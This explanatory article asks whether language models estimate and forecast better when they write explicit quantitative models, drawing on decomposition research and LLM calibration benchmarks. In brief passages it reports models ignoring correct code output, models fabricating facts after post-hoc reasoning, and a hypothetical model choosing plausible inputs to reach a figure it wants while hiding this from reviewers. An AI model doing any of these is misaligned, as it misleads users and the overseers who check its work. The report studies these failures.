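# Whether writing an explicit quantitative model improves a language model's judgments

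## Direct answers, written models and how they are scored

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. People ask these systems for facts, but also for estimates and forecasts, such as the size of a market, the cost of a policy or the chance that a candidate wins. Nobody can look up these answers, so the language model has to judge. It can simply state a number, or it can first write out a calculation with its inputs and formulas, run it, and answer from the result. The calculation takes more time and computing, and it looks more careful. Whether it improves the judgment and whether it helps a person checking the answer catch more mistakes are separate questions.

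A *direct answer* is a number, range or probability that a language model states without computing it from a written model. The answer is still direct if the language model reasons in prose first, at any length, because nobody can recompute the number from the prose. A *written model* is an explicit set of inputs, ranges and formulas, usually code, from which anyone can compute the answer and recompute it with different inputs.

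The simplest written model is a *Fermi estimate*, in which one breaks an unknown quantity into parts, puts a rough figure on each, and multiplies or adds them. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) collects 928 such problems from websites, quizzes and olympiads, including how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted. A *Monte Carlo simulation* gives a spread of possible results instead of a single number. The program draws a value for each uncertain input from its range, computes the result, repeats this many thousands of times, and records how the results are distributed. The method is standard well outside AI. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty, covers its use for formulas with any number of inputs.

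### One estimate, made both ways

Suppose someone asks a language model how many cups of coffee are sold per day in a city of one million people. It might answer directly that about 400,000 are sold, with a 90% range of 200,000 to 800,000 (numbers invented for illustration). A 90% range should contain the true value nine times in ten. The answer may well be good, since the language model has probably read a lot about coffee, but it doesn't show where the 400,000 came from or what would change it.

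A written model for the same question multiplies the population by three uncertain quantities: the share of people who drink coffee (50 to 70%), the share of their cups that they buy outside the home (20 to 50%), and the number of cups each drinker has per day (1 to 3). In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def draw(low, high, n=100_000):      # low and high: a 90% range
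    mu = (np.log(low) + np.log(high)) / 2
    sigma = (np.log(high) - np.log(low)) / (2 * 1.645)
    return rng.lognormal(mu, sigma, n)

cups = (1_000_000
        * draw(0.5, 0.7)    # share who drink coffee
        * draw(0.2, 0.5)    # share of cups bought outside the home
        * draw(1, 3))       # cups per drinker per day

print(np.percentile(cups, [5, 50, 95]))
```

The function `draw` turns each range into a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot fall below zero and have a long tail of high values. It places the ends of the range at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as the online estimation tool Guesstimate does. The median result is about 324,000 cups, with a 90% range of about 155,000 to 676,000.

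That range is narrower than the range of 100,000 to 1,050,000 that comes from multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends, because three independent inputs are rarely all low or all high together. If the errors in the inputs are correlated, contrary to this assumption of independence, the range should be wider. The code also shows how much each input contributes to the spread. Cups per drinker accounts for more than half of it (measured on the logarithmic scale) and the share of coffee drinkers for about a twentieth, so better data on cups per drinker would improve the estimate most. Omissions from the code are harder to notice, such as the coffee bought by commuters and tourists, which none of the three ranges allows for.

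For a yes-or-no question, the written model can be a probability formula. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which the language model first computes a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one of stock price movements, and converts it to odds. It then multiplies the odds by one factor for each piece of evidence. For example, a base probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't raises the odds to 0.75. A mildly unfavourable item with a factor of 0.8 then lowers them to 0.6, which is a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence do not overlap.

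### How the written model relates to the answer

Developers combine language models and code in at least three ways, and the code accounts for a different amount of the answer in each. The presence of code in a response therefore doesn't show how the answer was produced.

The tightest arrangement is a *computed answer*, in which the program's output is the final answer. *PAL* (2022) is an early example. Language models often made arithmetic or logical mistakes even after breaking a problem down correctly, so in *PAL* the language model wrote only the program, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to forecasting. Its language model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and assesses how well it fits each possible outcome, but never gives a forecast itself. A fixed formula produces the forecast by combining these assessments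 with a prior, the probability held before seeing the evidence.

The visible steps determine the answer only in this arrangement, so a reader can test them in a way that isn't possible with a paragraph of prose. A reader who thinks three cups a day is too high an upper end can change it to two, rerun the code, and see the median fall from 324,000 to about 265,000. In Chen and colleagues' system, a reader can delete one piece of evidence and see exactly how much the forecast changes.

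The inputs are still judgments, though. *Logic-LM* (2023) has a language model translate logic puzzles into symbols for a separate solver, and guarantees that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Unlike a logic puzzle, which has a correct formulation, the coffee question has several defensible ones, and the language model picks both the formula and the ranges by the same kind of judgment that would have produced a direct answer.

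The *advisory model* is looser, because the language model treats the program's output as one consideration among others and settles the final number itself. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment in which forecasting agents (language models that search, read and run code on their own) work this way. The agents are instructed to use code for whatever they can compute, from calendar arithmetic to simulated election outcomes, and to treat the result as one more piece of evidence. Because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess", they are also instructed to skip the code if they would have to invent the inputs.

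This advice is sensible, and a careful human analyst would also override a formula that ignores recent news. But the agent then adjusts the computed number either in prose or without showing how. If the code prints 32% and the agent answers 45%, the code does not explain the difference.

Overruling the code does not always improve the answer, because a language model can run code that returns the correct result and then not use it. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, that can run Python while working on mathematics problems. Among the wrong answers, 40 to 60% showed a conflict between the language model's own reasoning and its code's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the model went with its reasoning. In one example the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model reasoned its way to 18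 in prose and gave 18 as its final answer. Cases where the model ignored correct output made up at least 15% of errors for every model and problem set in the analysis. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points when the researchers added a step that told the model to accept the code's result if it had written the code with high confidence, and to think again otherwise. These are fairly small models working on problems with one right answer, so we should not assume the same rates for frontier systems making forecasts.

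In the loosest arrangement, the *after-the-fact model*, the language model already has its answer and writes the calculation to support it. The direct evidence that this happens comes from prose reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small language models yes-or-no questions and read their internal activity just before the written reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms, social conduct and, in most of the models, sport, a simple statistical probe predicted the final answer very well from that activity alone. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the opposite answer, the language models often switched, and some of them made up facts to support the new answer, including that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

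The probe did much worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning also raised accuracy most. So the reasoning seems to help produce the answer when the language model cannot answer without it, and to come after the answer is already settled when it can. Code may not behave exactly as prose does. But if the pattern carries over, a calculation is most likely to merely justify a number the model already had when the subject is familiar and an estimate comes easily.

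### Scoring ranges and probabilities

The basic measure for ranges is *coverage*, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain it. If only thirteen do, coverage is 65% and the ranges are too narrow, which is what overconfidence means for a numerical estimate. Language models have been very overconfident in this sense. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models of the time for ranges on Fermi problems and found that their 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's was 63% for 90% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

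Coverage alone is easy to game, because a range from zero to ten billion cups will always contain the answer. Epstein and colleagues therefore also use the Winkler score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the range misses the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is twenty times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range. If true coffee sales are 450,000 cups, the simulated range of 155,000 to 676,000 contains that figure and scores its width, 521,000. A range of 300,000 to 380,000 is only 80,000 wide but misses by 70,000, so it scores 80,000 + 20 × 70,000 = 1,480,000.

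For probabilities the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not as 0:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Cao and colleagues found that prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, scored 0.149 on one of their sets of yes-or-no questions. Scores from different question sets are not comparable. The market scored 0.498 on the evaluation events of Ye and colleagues, which also came from Polymarket but mostly had more than two possible outcomes.

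*Expected calibration error* measures one part of forecasting skill, how closely stated confidence matches how often forecasts come true. It groups forecasts by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a forecaster gives 70% to ten events, of which five happen, and 90% to thirty events, of which twenty-seven happen, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the weighted average is (10 × 0.20 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.05.

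Forecasts can have a low calibration error without being useful. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Another who says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09.

### Four possible benefits

A written model could improve accuracy, improve calibration, make errors easier to find, or show how the answer was reached to an overseer, meaning a person or another AI system that checks the answer before anyone relies on it. Evidence for one of these benefits is weak evidence for the others. An early experiment shows how much even accuracy depends on the setting.

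Kalyan and colleagues trained the language model T5 to answer Fermi problems both directly and by writing a small program. Their score gives 1 for an exact answer and subtracts a third of a point for each factor of ten of error. With the relevant facts supplied, the programs did better, scoring 0.36 against 0.18 for direct answers. When T5 had to come up with the facts itself, the programs did worse, scoring 0.04 against 0.21 for direct answers, which was about as good as answering "1,000" to every question. T5 is far behind current systems, so the absolute scores mean little now, but the reversal still shows that the benefit of calculation depended on sound inputs.

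Calibration also depends on the inputs. The 90% range for coffee comes entirely from the input ranges, so if a language model sets those too narrow, as the results of Epstein and colleagues suggest it might, the simulation's range will also be overconfident but look more scientific. Overconfidence can also be reduced without a written model. Epstein and colleagues measured how far a language model's ranges had missed on earlier questions and widened its new ranges to match. This brought coverage close to the stated levels and more than halved the Winkler score of the 99% ranges.

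Errors can be easy to see in a written model even when the answer looks fine. One of the T5 programs estimated how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment by multiplying 10,000 people in the air by 10 "stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, scored 0.98 against a reference answer of 85,090, although the calculation is clearly nonsense.

A correct calculation doesn't necessarily show how a language model arrived at its answer. If 65% of residents drink coffee, at 2 cups a day each, and buy 38% of those cups while out, the city buys 494,000 cups a day. If the inputs are instead 55%, 1.3 cups and 25%, it buys 179,000. All these inputs lie within the ranges given earlier, so a reviewer checking either version line by line would find nothing to correct. A model with an incentive to give a high or low figure could choose inputs that produce it, and the reviewer couldn't tell without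 knowing what other inputs it had tried.

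## When splitting an estimate into parts should help

A written model replaces one judgment with several. The coffee program, for example, needs three ranges instead of one, and each can be wrong. Splitting an estimate improves accuracy only if the combined error from the parts is smaller than the error in a direct answer. For quantities calculated by multiplication, a short derivation gives the exact condition.

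### How errors combine in a product

Suppose the true quantity is Q = x₁ × x₂ × x₃, and an estimator puts a figure x̂ᵢ on each part. It is convenient to measure errors as logarithms, eᵢ = ln(x̂ᵢ / xᵢ). A perfect estimate then has an error of zero, and an estimate twice too high is exactly as bad as one at half the true value. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the error in the answer is the sum of the errors in the parts:

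ln(Q̂ / Q) = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

When errors are independent, their variances add. If σᵢ is the spread (the standard deviation) of the log error in part i, the spread of the answer is

σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

and splitting helps when σ_total is smaller than σ_direct, the spread of the error in a direct answer.

Errors in different directions partly cancel, which makes this condition easier to meet. Three equally uncertain parts give a total spread about 1.7 times that of each part (the square root of three), rather than three times. If a direct answer is typically off by a factor of 10, an estimate with four equally uncertain parts is as accurate when each part is typically off by a factor of about 3.2. If each part is typically off by a factor of only 2, the product is typically off by a factor of 4.

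A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the spreads in the coffee example follow from its ranges. They are 0.102 for the share of residents who drink coffee, 0.279 for the share of cups bought outside the home and 0.334 for cups per drinker:

√(0.102² + 0.279² + 0.334²) ≈ 0.447

The direct answer was 400,000 cups, with a 90% range of 200,000 to 800,000, a spread of 0.421. If both sets of ranges are well calibrated, splitting makes this estimate slightly worse. A survey that narrowed cups per drinker from 1–3 to 1.5–2.5 would reverse that by reducing the total spread to 0.335. Knowing the exact share of coffee drinkers would reduce it only to 0.435. Splitting a question therefore helps when the answers to the parts that matter most are known or can be looked up.

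An estimator can also keep both answers and average them. If their errors were independent, the geometric mean of the two coffee estimates, about 360,000 cups, would have a spread of 0.307, smaller than that of either estimate alone. MacGregor's handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* similarly suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results. Combining estimates helps less if the same misconception affects all of them.

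### Correlated, overconfident and omitted inputs

Errors in the parts are often not independent. Someone who pictures the city as full of cafés may set all three coffee inputs too high, and then nothing cancels. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two parts that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. In general, if the errors in parts i and j have correlation ρᵢⱼ, each pair of parts adds a term to the variance:

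σ_total² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ  (the second sum runs over all pairs)

Errors in the parts add up to a larger total error when they are positively correlated, and a smaller one when they are negatively correlated, because one part then tends to be too low when another is too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of parts, the coffee spread rises from 0.447 to 0.596, and the correct 90% range becomes 122,000 to 864,000 cups. The program still prints 155,000 to 676,000, which now contains the true value only about 78% of the time. Positive correlation also makes splitting harder to justify. In the example with four parts, each part must now be within a factor of about 2.1, instead of 3.2, to match a direct answer that is off by a factor of 10.

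Overconfident inputs reduce coverage more. Suppose every input range is half as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale, so the range for cups per drinker should be about 0.6 to 5.2 instead of 1 to 3. The range for the answer should then be 75,000 to 1.4 million cups. The program still gives the same output, but its coverage falls to about 59%. Each input range also has 59% coverage, so the simulation doesn't reduce the overconfidence at all. This figure is plausible, since Epstein and colleagues measured coverage almost this low. If the input ranges are half as wide as they should be and the inputs are also correlated at 0.5, coverage is about 46%.

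Coverage depends on which range is too narrow. It drops to 69% if only the range for cups per drinker is half as wide as it should be, but stays at 87% if only the range for the share of coffee drinkers is. A reviewer with time to check one input should therefore check the one that contributes most to the spread.

An omitted factor is worse in one respect, because it has no input range to widen. If the commuters and tourists missing from the coffee program raise sales by 40%, the median should be about 454,000 cups instead of 324,000, and the printed range covers the truth about 81% of the time. In nearly all the misses, true sales are above the top of the range. Running ten million draws instead of 100,000 would not help, since extra draws only reduce the random noise in the output.

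### Experiments on splitting quantities

Psychologists tested splitting estimates into parts on people decades before language models existed, and the early results were impressive. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, including the number of families in the United States and the pounds of tobacco the country produced in a year. In each class, about half the students, chosen at random, answered directly. The others answered a series of easier questions, such as how many people smoked cigarettes and how many cigarettes there are in a pound of tobacco, and the researchers calculated the estimates from those answers. The score was an error factor, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller.

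Splitting the estimate did significantly better than estimating directly in nine of thirteen comparisons and worse in one. It helped most on hard questions and made little difference for the number of families, which students already estimated well. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones. On the hardest question, how many postcards Philadelphia schools sent in for a radio contest, splitting reduced the median error in one group from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

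The contest also shows how splitting an estimate can expose a mistake. The published article gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong note that nobody caught the misprint in proofreading and that later papers repeated it. Dividing by the roughly five million people in the area would have revealed the error, because it gives more than 13,000 handwritten cards per resident.

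In the 1975 experiment the students did not have to work out how to split the problems, because two of the researchers and another professor had done it for them. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, varied how much of this help people had. They asked 16 questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ, at five levels of aid:

- a complete recipe, with every part to estimate and instructions for combining them
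- the same parts without the instructions, after which people gave their own final figure
- a request to list relevant factors and estimate each one before answering
- a request to list relevant factors only
- no help

In general, people were more accurate and agreed more with each other when the aid was more structured. The difference between the first two levels resembles the difference between a computed answer and an advisory model, so this is some evidence for using the formula's result as the estimate. But the researchers wrote the formulas in the experiment, and they pointed out that in practice estimators have to devise their own.

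People seem to get much less from splits they devise themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students devise their own splits for two problems. These students did worse on both than 11 students given ready-made splits, although the differences were not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) ran a larger test in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*. Participants judged whether a wrong answer to an estimation question was too high or too low. After four questions, they had a tutorial on building a calculation from facts they knew or could estimate, and then wrote one for each of four more questions. Most of them learned to do this, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, and practice alone could explain part of the rise. Even when the calculation was sound, wrong facts could seriously bias the result.

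MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with very large numbers that people were highly uncertain about, because people have little feel for such numbers and splitting can avoid them. They first reanalysed the 1975 and 1988 data. On six large, uncertain quantities from the 1988 experiment, splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five smaller quantities that people broadly agreed on, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They sorted the problems partly by how much people disagreed, which favours this result because strong disagreement usually comes with large errors in direct estimates. Their new experiment is a better test, with ten new problems and 280 people, recruited through newspaper advertisements, who were randomly assigned to direct or split questions.

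| Quantity (US unless stated) | Reference answer | Error factor, direct | Error factor, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
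| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but that number is the median difference between the error factors with and without splitting. Dividing one factor by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large but comes mainly from three of the problems. The harm on small quantities is less certain. Splitting significantly increased the error only for the question about Argentine immigrants, and it significantly reduced the error for the coin question.

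Splitting failed on the immigrant question, as the arithmetic predicts, because the parts were as hard to estimate as the answer itself and their errors were not independent. The middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 10 when people estimated directly and almost 140 when they split the question. One part was the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. The wheat question met all the conditions for splitting to help. Its parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and splitting reduced the error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7.

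The number of digits therefore probably matters only as a proxy for whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The number also depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco has more digits in inches than in miles. Baron (1991) argued more generally, in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, that splitting is a way of extending thought, so it helps where thinking would otherwise be poor and may get in the way where thinking is already adequate.

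The effect on calibration was smaller. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their answers were to fall within 10% of the true value. People who answered directly expected this 38.9% of the time and achieved it 10.9% of the time. With split questions, they expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Overconfidence fell from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points only because people were less confident; slightly fewer of their answers were within 10%. A 1993 experiment by Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, which gave participants the US population, also tested both accuracy and calibration. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, those participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

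Nearly all these experiments concern almanac facts, and there is less evidence on forecasts. In a 2006 review quoted in the essay *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, Lawrence and colleagues found few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group. In one, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. In another, it helped to estimate the effect of each special event separately. The reviewers also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgments tire people out.

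### Splitting a probability

The arithmetic is different for probabilities, and in one common case more favourable. Suppose someone wants the chance that a bill passes, which depends on who wins an election. The forecaster can estimate the chance under each winner and weight the two by the chance of each result:

P(pass) = P(pass | A wins) × P(A wins) + P(pass | A loses) × P(A loses)

If party A has a 50% chance of winning, and a bill has a 70% chance of passing if A wins and a 30% chance if A loses, the bill's overall chance of passing is 50%. Suppose each of the three estimates has an independent random error of 10 percentage points. The error in the overall estimate is then about √(0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 10² + 0.4² × 10²), or 8 points, which is smaller than the error in any of the inputs. This is because the formula takes a weighted average of the two conditional estimates, and averaging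 reduces noise. But if the conditional chances are harder to judge and have errors of 15 points, the error in the overall estimate is about 11 points, and a direct estimate with an error of 10 points would be better.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) works out this kind of relationship in general. It uses a measurement model from psychological testing to derive the random error in a split probability from the properties of its parts, which shows how much error splitting would add or remove. The result is theoretical and covers only random error, not consistent bias. If a forecaster puts both conditional chances 10 points too high, the answer will also be 10 points too high.

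Later experiments found the expected benefit. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) had graduate business students answer 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by giving conditional probabilities, which a formula then combined. The students repeated the questionnaire so that the researchers could measure how much their answers varied. The combined probabilities were more stable than the direct ones and more accurate on a quadratic score, a type that includes the Brier score. The researchers concluded that the formula reduced random error and made extreme probabilities less common.

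Splitting an estimate into a chain of necessary steps is riskier. If an event requires seven steps and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the event has a 48% chance. If the forecaster puts each step at 80%, the answer falls to 21%. The modest underestimates compound and more than halve the result, just as errors compound when two inputs are both 20% too high. Critics of the method argue that it reliably gives probabilities that are too low. This can happen when people forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely, or when the list of steps leaves out other routes to the same event.

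### Simple formulas against expert judgment

A separate body of research is about whether experts should combine the evidence themselves or leave that to a formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl started it in 1954 with a book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. A formula might, for example, use test scores and records to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. In all of the book's roughly twenty comparisons, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, where he reports that the clinician did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies from many fields.

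The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes distinguished proper linear models, which weight factors to best predict the outcome, from improper ones, which set the weights by a cruder method, such as weighting every factor equally. Both predicted numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, better than experts' intuition did. If equal weights are good enough, much of the advantage must come from choosing relevant factors and treating every case the same way. Experts are often good at choosing the factors but bad at applying them consistently.

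Bishop and Trout state in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* that formulas are at least as reliable as experts, provided both have the same evidence. One of their examples is a rule that accounts for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines, more than expert tasters' predictions do.

The main reply is that an expert may notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl made this point himself, and the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* recounts his example. A formula may give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In the terms used above, the broken leg is an omitted factor, because the formula was built on ordinary evenings.

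The reply is right about true broken legs, but the expert also has to recognise them reliably. Suppose a formula gets eighty of a hundred yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert reverses ten of them. If those ten are typical cases, the formula had eight of them right, so the total falls to seventy-four. The expert improves on the formula only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases the expert reversed. Experts are unlikely to achieve this if they override the formula whenever a case feels unusual, but they might if they do so only for a short list of decisive facts.

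### What could carry over to language models

The arithmetic applies to any estimator, but experiments have to measure how large the errors are and how strongly they correlate. Both could differ a lot between people and language models. When one language model estimates every part, a misconception from its training data can affect several of them. Researchers could measure this by asking the model to estimate parts whose true values are known and checking whether its errors tend to go in the same direction.

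Splitting an estimate helps people with large numbers, but it may not help a language model in the same way. Most people in 1994 could not say how big the United States is in square miles, but a language model has read the figure many times and can recall it. MacGregor and Armstrong did not expect splitting to help with well-known numbers, however large, and many almanac facts are well known to a language model. It is more likely to have trouble with quantities that nobody has published, such as the sales of a product that does not exist yet. Fatigue from answering many questions also affects people but not language models.

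The benefit is harder to predict when language models devise their own splits. They can write a complete and tidy calculation for almost any question, but most of the participants Lichtenstein and colleagues trained could do that too, and it improved their decisions very little. Wrong facts were a serious problem for those participants and can also spoil a language model's calculation. A system that looks up its inputs has an advantage over the participants, but if it also looks up facts before answering directly, a fair comparison has to give both methods the same facts.

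The amount of thinking is another confound. In the 1975 experiment, few of the students who answered directly wrote down any calculations, so the split questions may have helped partly by making people think longer. A language model can reason through the parts in prose before it gives a direct answer, which leaves less room for a written model to improve the answer. The blogger niplav (2024) ran an early test with GPT-4 on 100 forecasting questions. One prompt asked for only a probability, and the other asked for a list of necessary conditions, a probability for each and their product. The second prompt got a much better log score, −0.206 against −0.439 (closer to zero is better). But the first prompt ruled out written reasoning, so the gain could have come from longer thinking. niplav suspected this too, and guessed that simply telling the model to think step by step would work even better.

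The reduction in random error could well carry over to language models, since they also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. But averaging those answers is an easy way to reduce random error without splitting the estimate. A conditional formula with three inputs should therefore be compared with the average of three direct answers. Neither method removes an error that the model makes every time.

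The research on formulas supports written models least directly. Meehl's formulas combined factors with a proven link to the outcome and applied the same rule to every case, so people could check their accuracy. A language model usually writes a new formula for each question, with inputs and weights it chooses itself, so the formula has no track record. The finding applies best to a system that keeps one fixed formula and uses the language model only to judge the inputs, as long as the system doesn't count overlapping evidence twice.

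## Experiments on numerical estimates by language models

A simulated range depends on the input ranges that the language model chooses. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how good language models' ranges are, using quantities whose true values the researchers know. Nearly all collect direct answers, which provide a baseline for judging written quantitative models. Only a few experiments compare the two methods, and those mostly use small language models or problems with exact answers.

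### Ranges for Fermi questions

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 questions from Science Olympiad competitions, half for tuning and half for testing. One is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the language models answer with a range between two whole powers of ten. They may reason briefly first but don't run code, so these are direct answers.

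Epstein and colleagues suggest that the plateau in GPT-4o-mini's coverage, which hardly changed when they asked for more confidence, comes from a "perception tunnel". In their account, the language model has a full distribution over possible answers, but each time it answers it uses only one continuous slice of that distribution, in a random position. It then gives a range that would be correct if the slice were the whole distribution. If the slice holds a share β of the probability and the full distribution is sound, a range with stated level 1 − α has

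coverage = (1 − α) × β

With β = 0.65, coverage should be about 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, which is close to the measured 63%, 59% and 64%. Under the theory's assumptions, asking the same question many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends gives the correct 90% range, whatever the size of the slice. But a plateau in coverage is weak evidence for the theory, because a language model that habitually gave ranges of the same width at every confidence level would also produce one.

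There is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges leave out some of its uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different powers of ten as its next word. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three confidence levels. But the wider ranges were not always more useful. Their Winkler score, for which lower is better, was better at the 99% level but worse at the 90% level (33.3, against 27.9 for the stated ranges).

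### Correcting ranges with past misses

The correction that worked best in FermiEval is called *conformal prediction*. It needs a set of past questions with known answers, and has four steps:

1. Ask the language model for a range, from L to U, on each of n past questions.
2. For each question, compute the miss, s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true value. The miss is negative if the range contains y.
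3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. On each new question, lower L by q and raise U by q.

With 19 past questions and a target of 90%, k is 18. If the 18th smallest miss is two powers of ten, a new range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ widens to 10² to 10⁸. The method works because the miss on a new question of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest past miss is therefore at least 18 in 20.

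The correction reduced the average Winkler score of 90% ranges by about 25%, a much smaller reduction than for 99% ranges. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and only if the new questions resemble those used to learn the correction, so a correction learned from olympiad problems may fail on market sizes. This version also widens every range by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard.

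Conformal prediction works for any range, including one from a Monte Carlo simulation. With enough past questions, it can correct average overconfidence whether the language model estimates a range directly or writes a quantitative model first. Writing the quantitative model is therefore worth the extra work only if it does more than widen the ranges.

### Estimates compared with real data

Language models may have seen well-known Fermi problems in training. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by using 178 statistics computed from large data sets on health, job postings and company finance, mostly for randomly chosen subgroups. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. The answer is unlikely to appear in any text, but someone who knows the subject could estimate it.

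The language models reasoned in prose and then stated a probability distribution for the true value, choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and setting its parameters. Answering in this form allows new kinds of error. The prompt includes a warning that a lognormal distribution needs the logarithm of the median, so entering 30 for a price of about 30 dollars gives a median of 10 trillion dollars. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made such large mistakes with units that the researchers excluded it from most of the analysis.

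Renda and colleagues compared each estimate with one based on a nearly flat prior and a few randomly drawn records, such as five patients or five job postings. They also used the language model's distribution as the prior and updated it with the same records. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Data set | Records drawn | Language model alone beats records alone | Language model plus records beats records alone |
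|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Job postings | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Company finance | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Company finance | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Health | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| Health | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

Five records are a small sample, yet o4-mini's estimates were clearly more accurate than the five-record estimates only on health. The other language models' average errors were generally no smaller than those of the five-record estimates. One reason is that all the model families tended to overestimate, while estimates from random records are noisy but unbiased. The company finance results are probably different because a few huge deals dominate the averages, so estimates from even thirty records can be far off.

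A language model's estimate that is no better than five records can still reduce error when combined with them. If the two have independent and typically equally large errors, their average has an error about 29% smaller, the same as with ten records. Overconfidence reduces this gain but need not eliminate it. If the language model's stated spread is half what it should be, Bayes' rule gives its estimate four times the weight of the records, and the combined error is still about 18% smaller than with the records alone. For a written model, this suggests collecting even a few real observations for the input that matters most and combining them with the language model's range.

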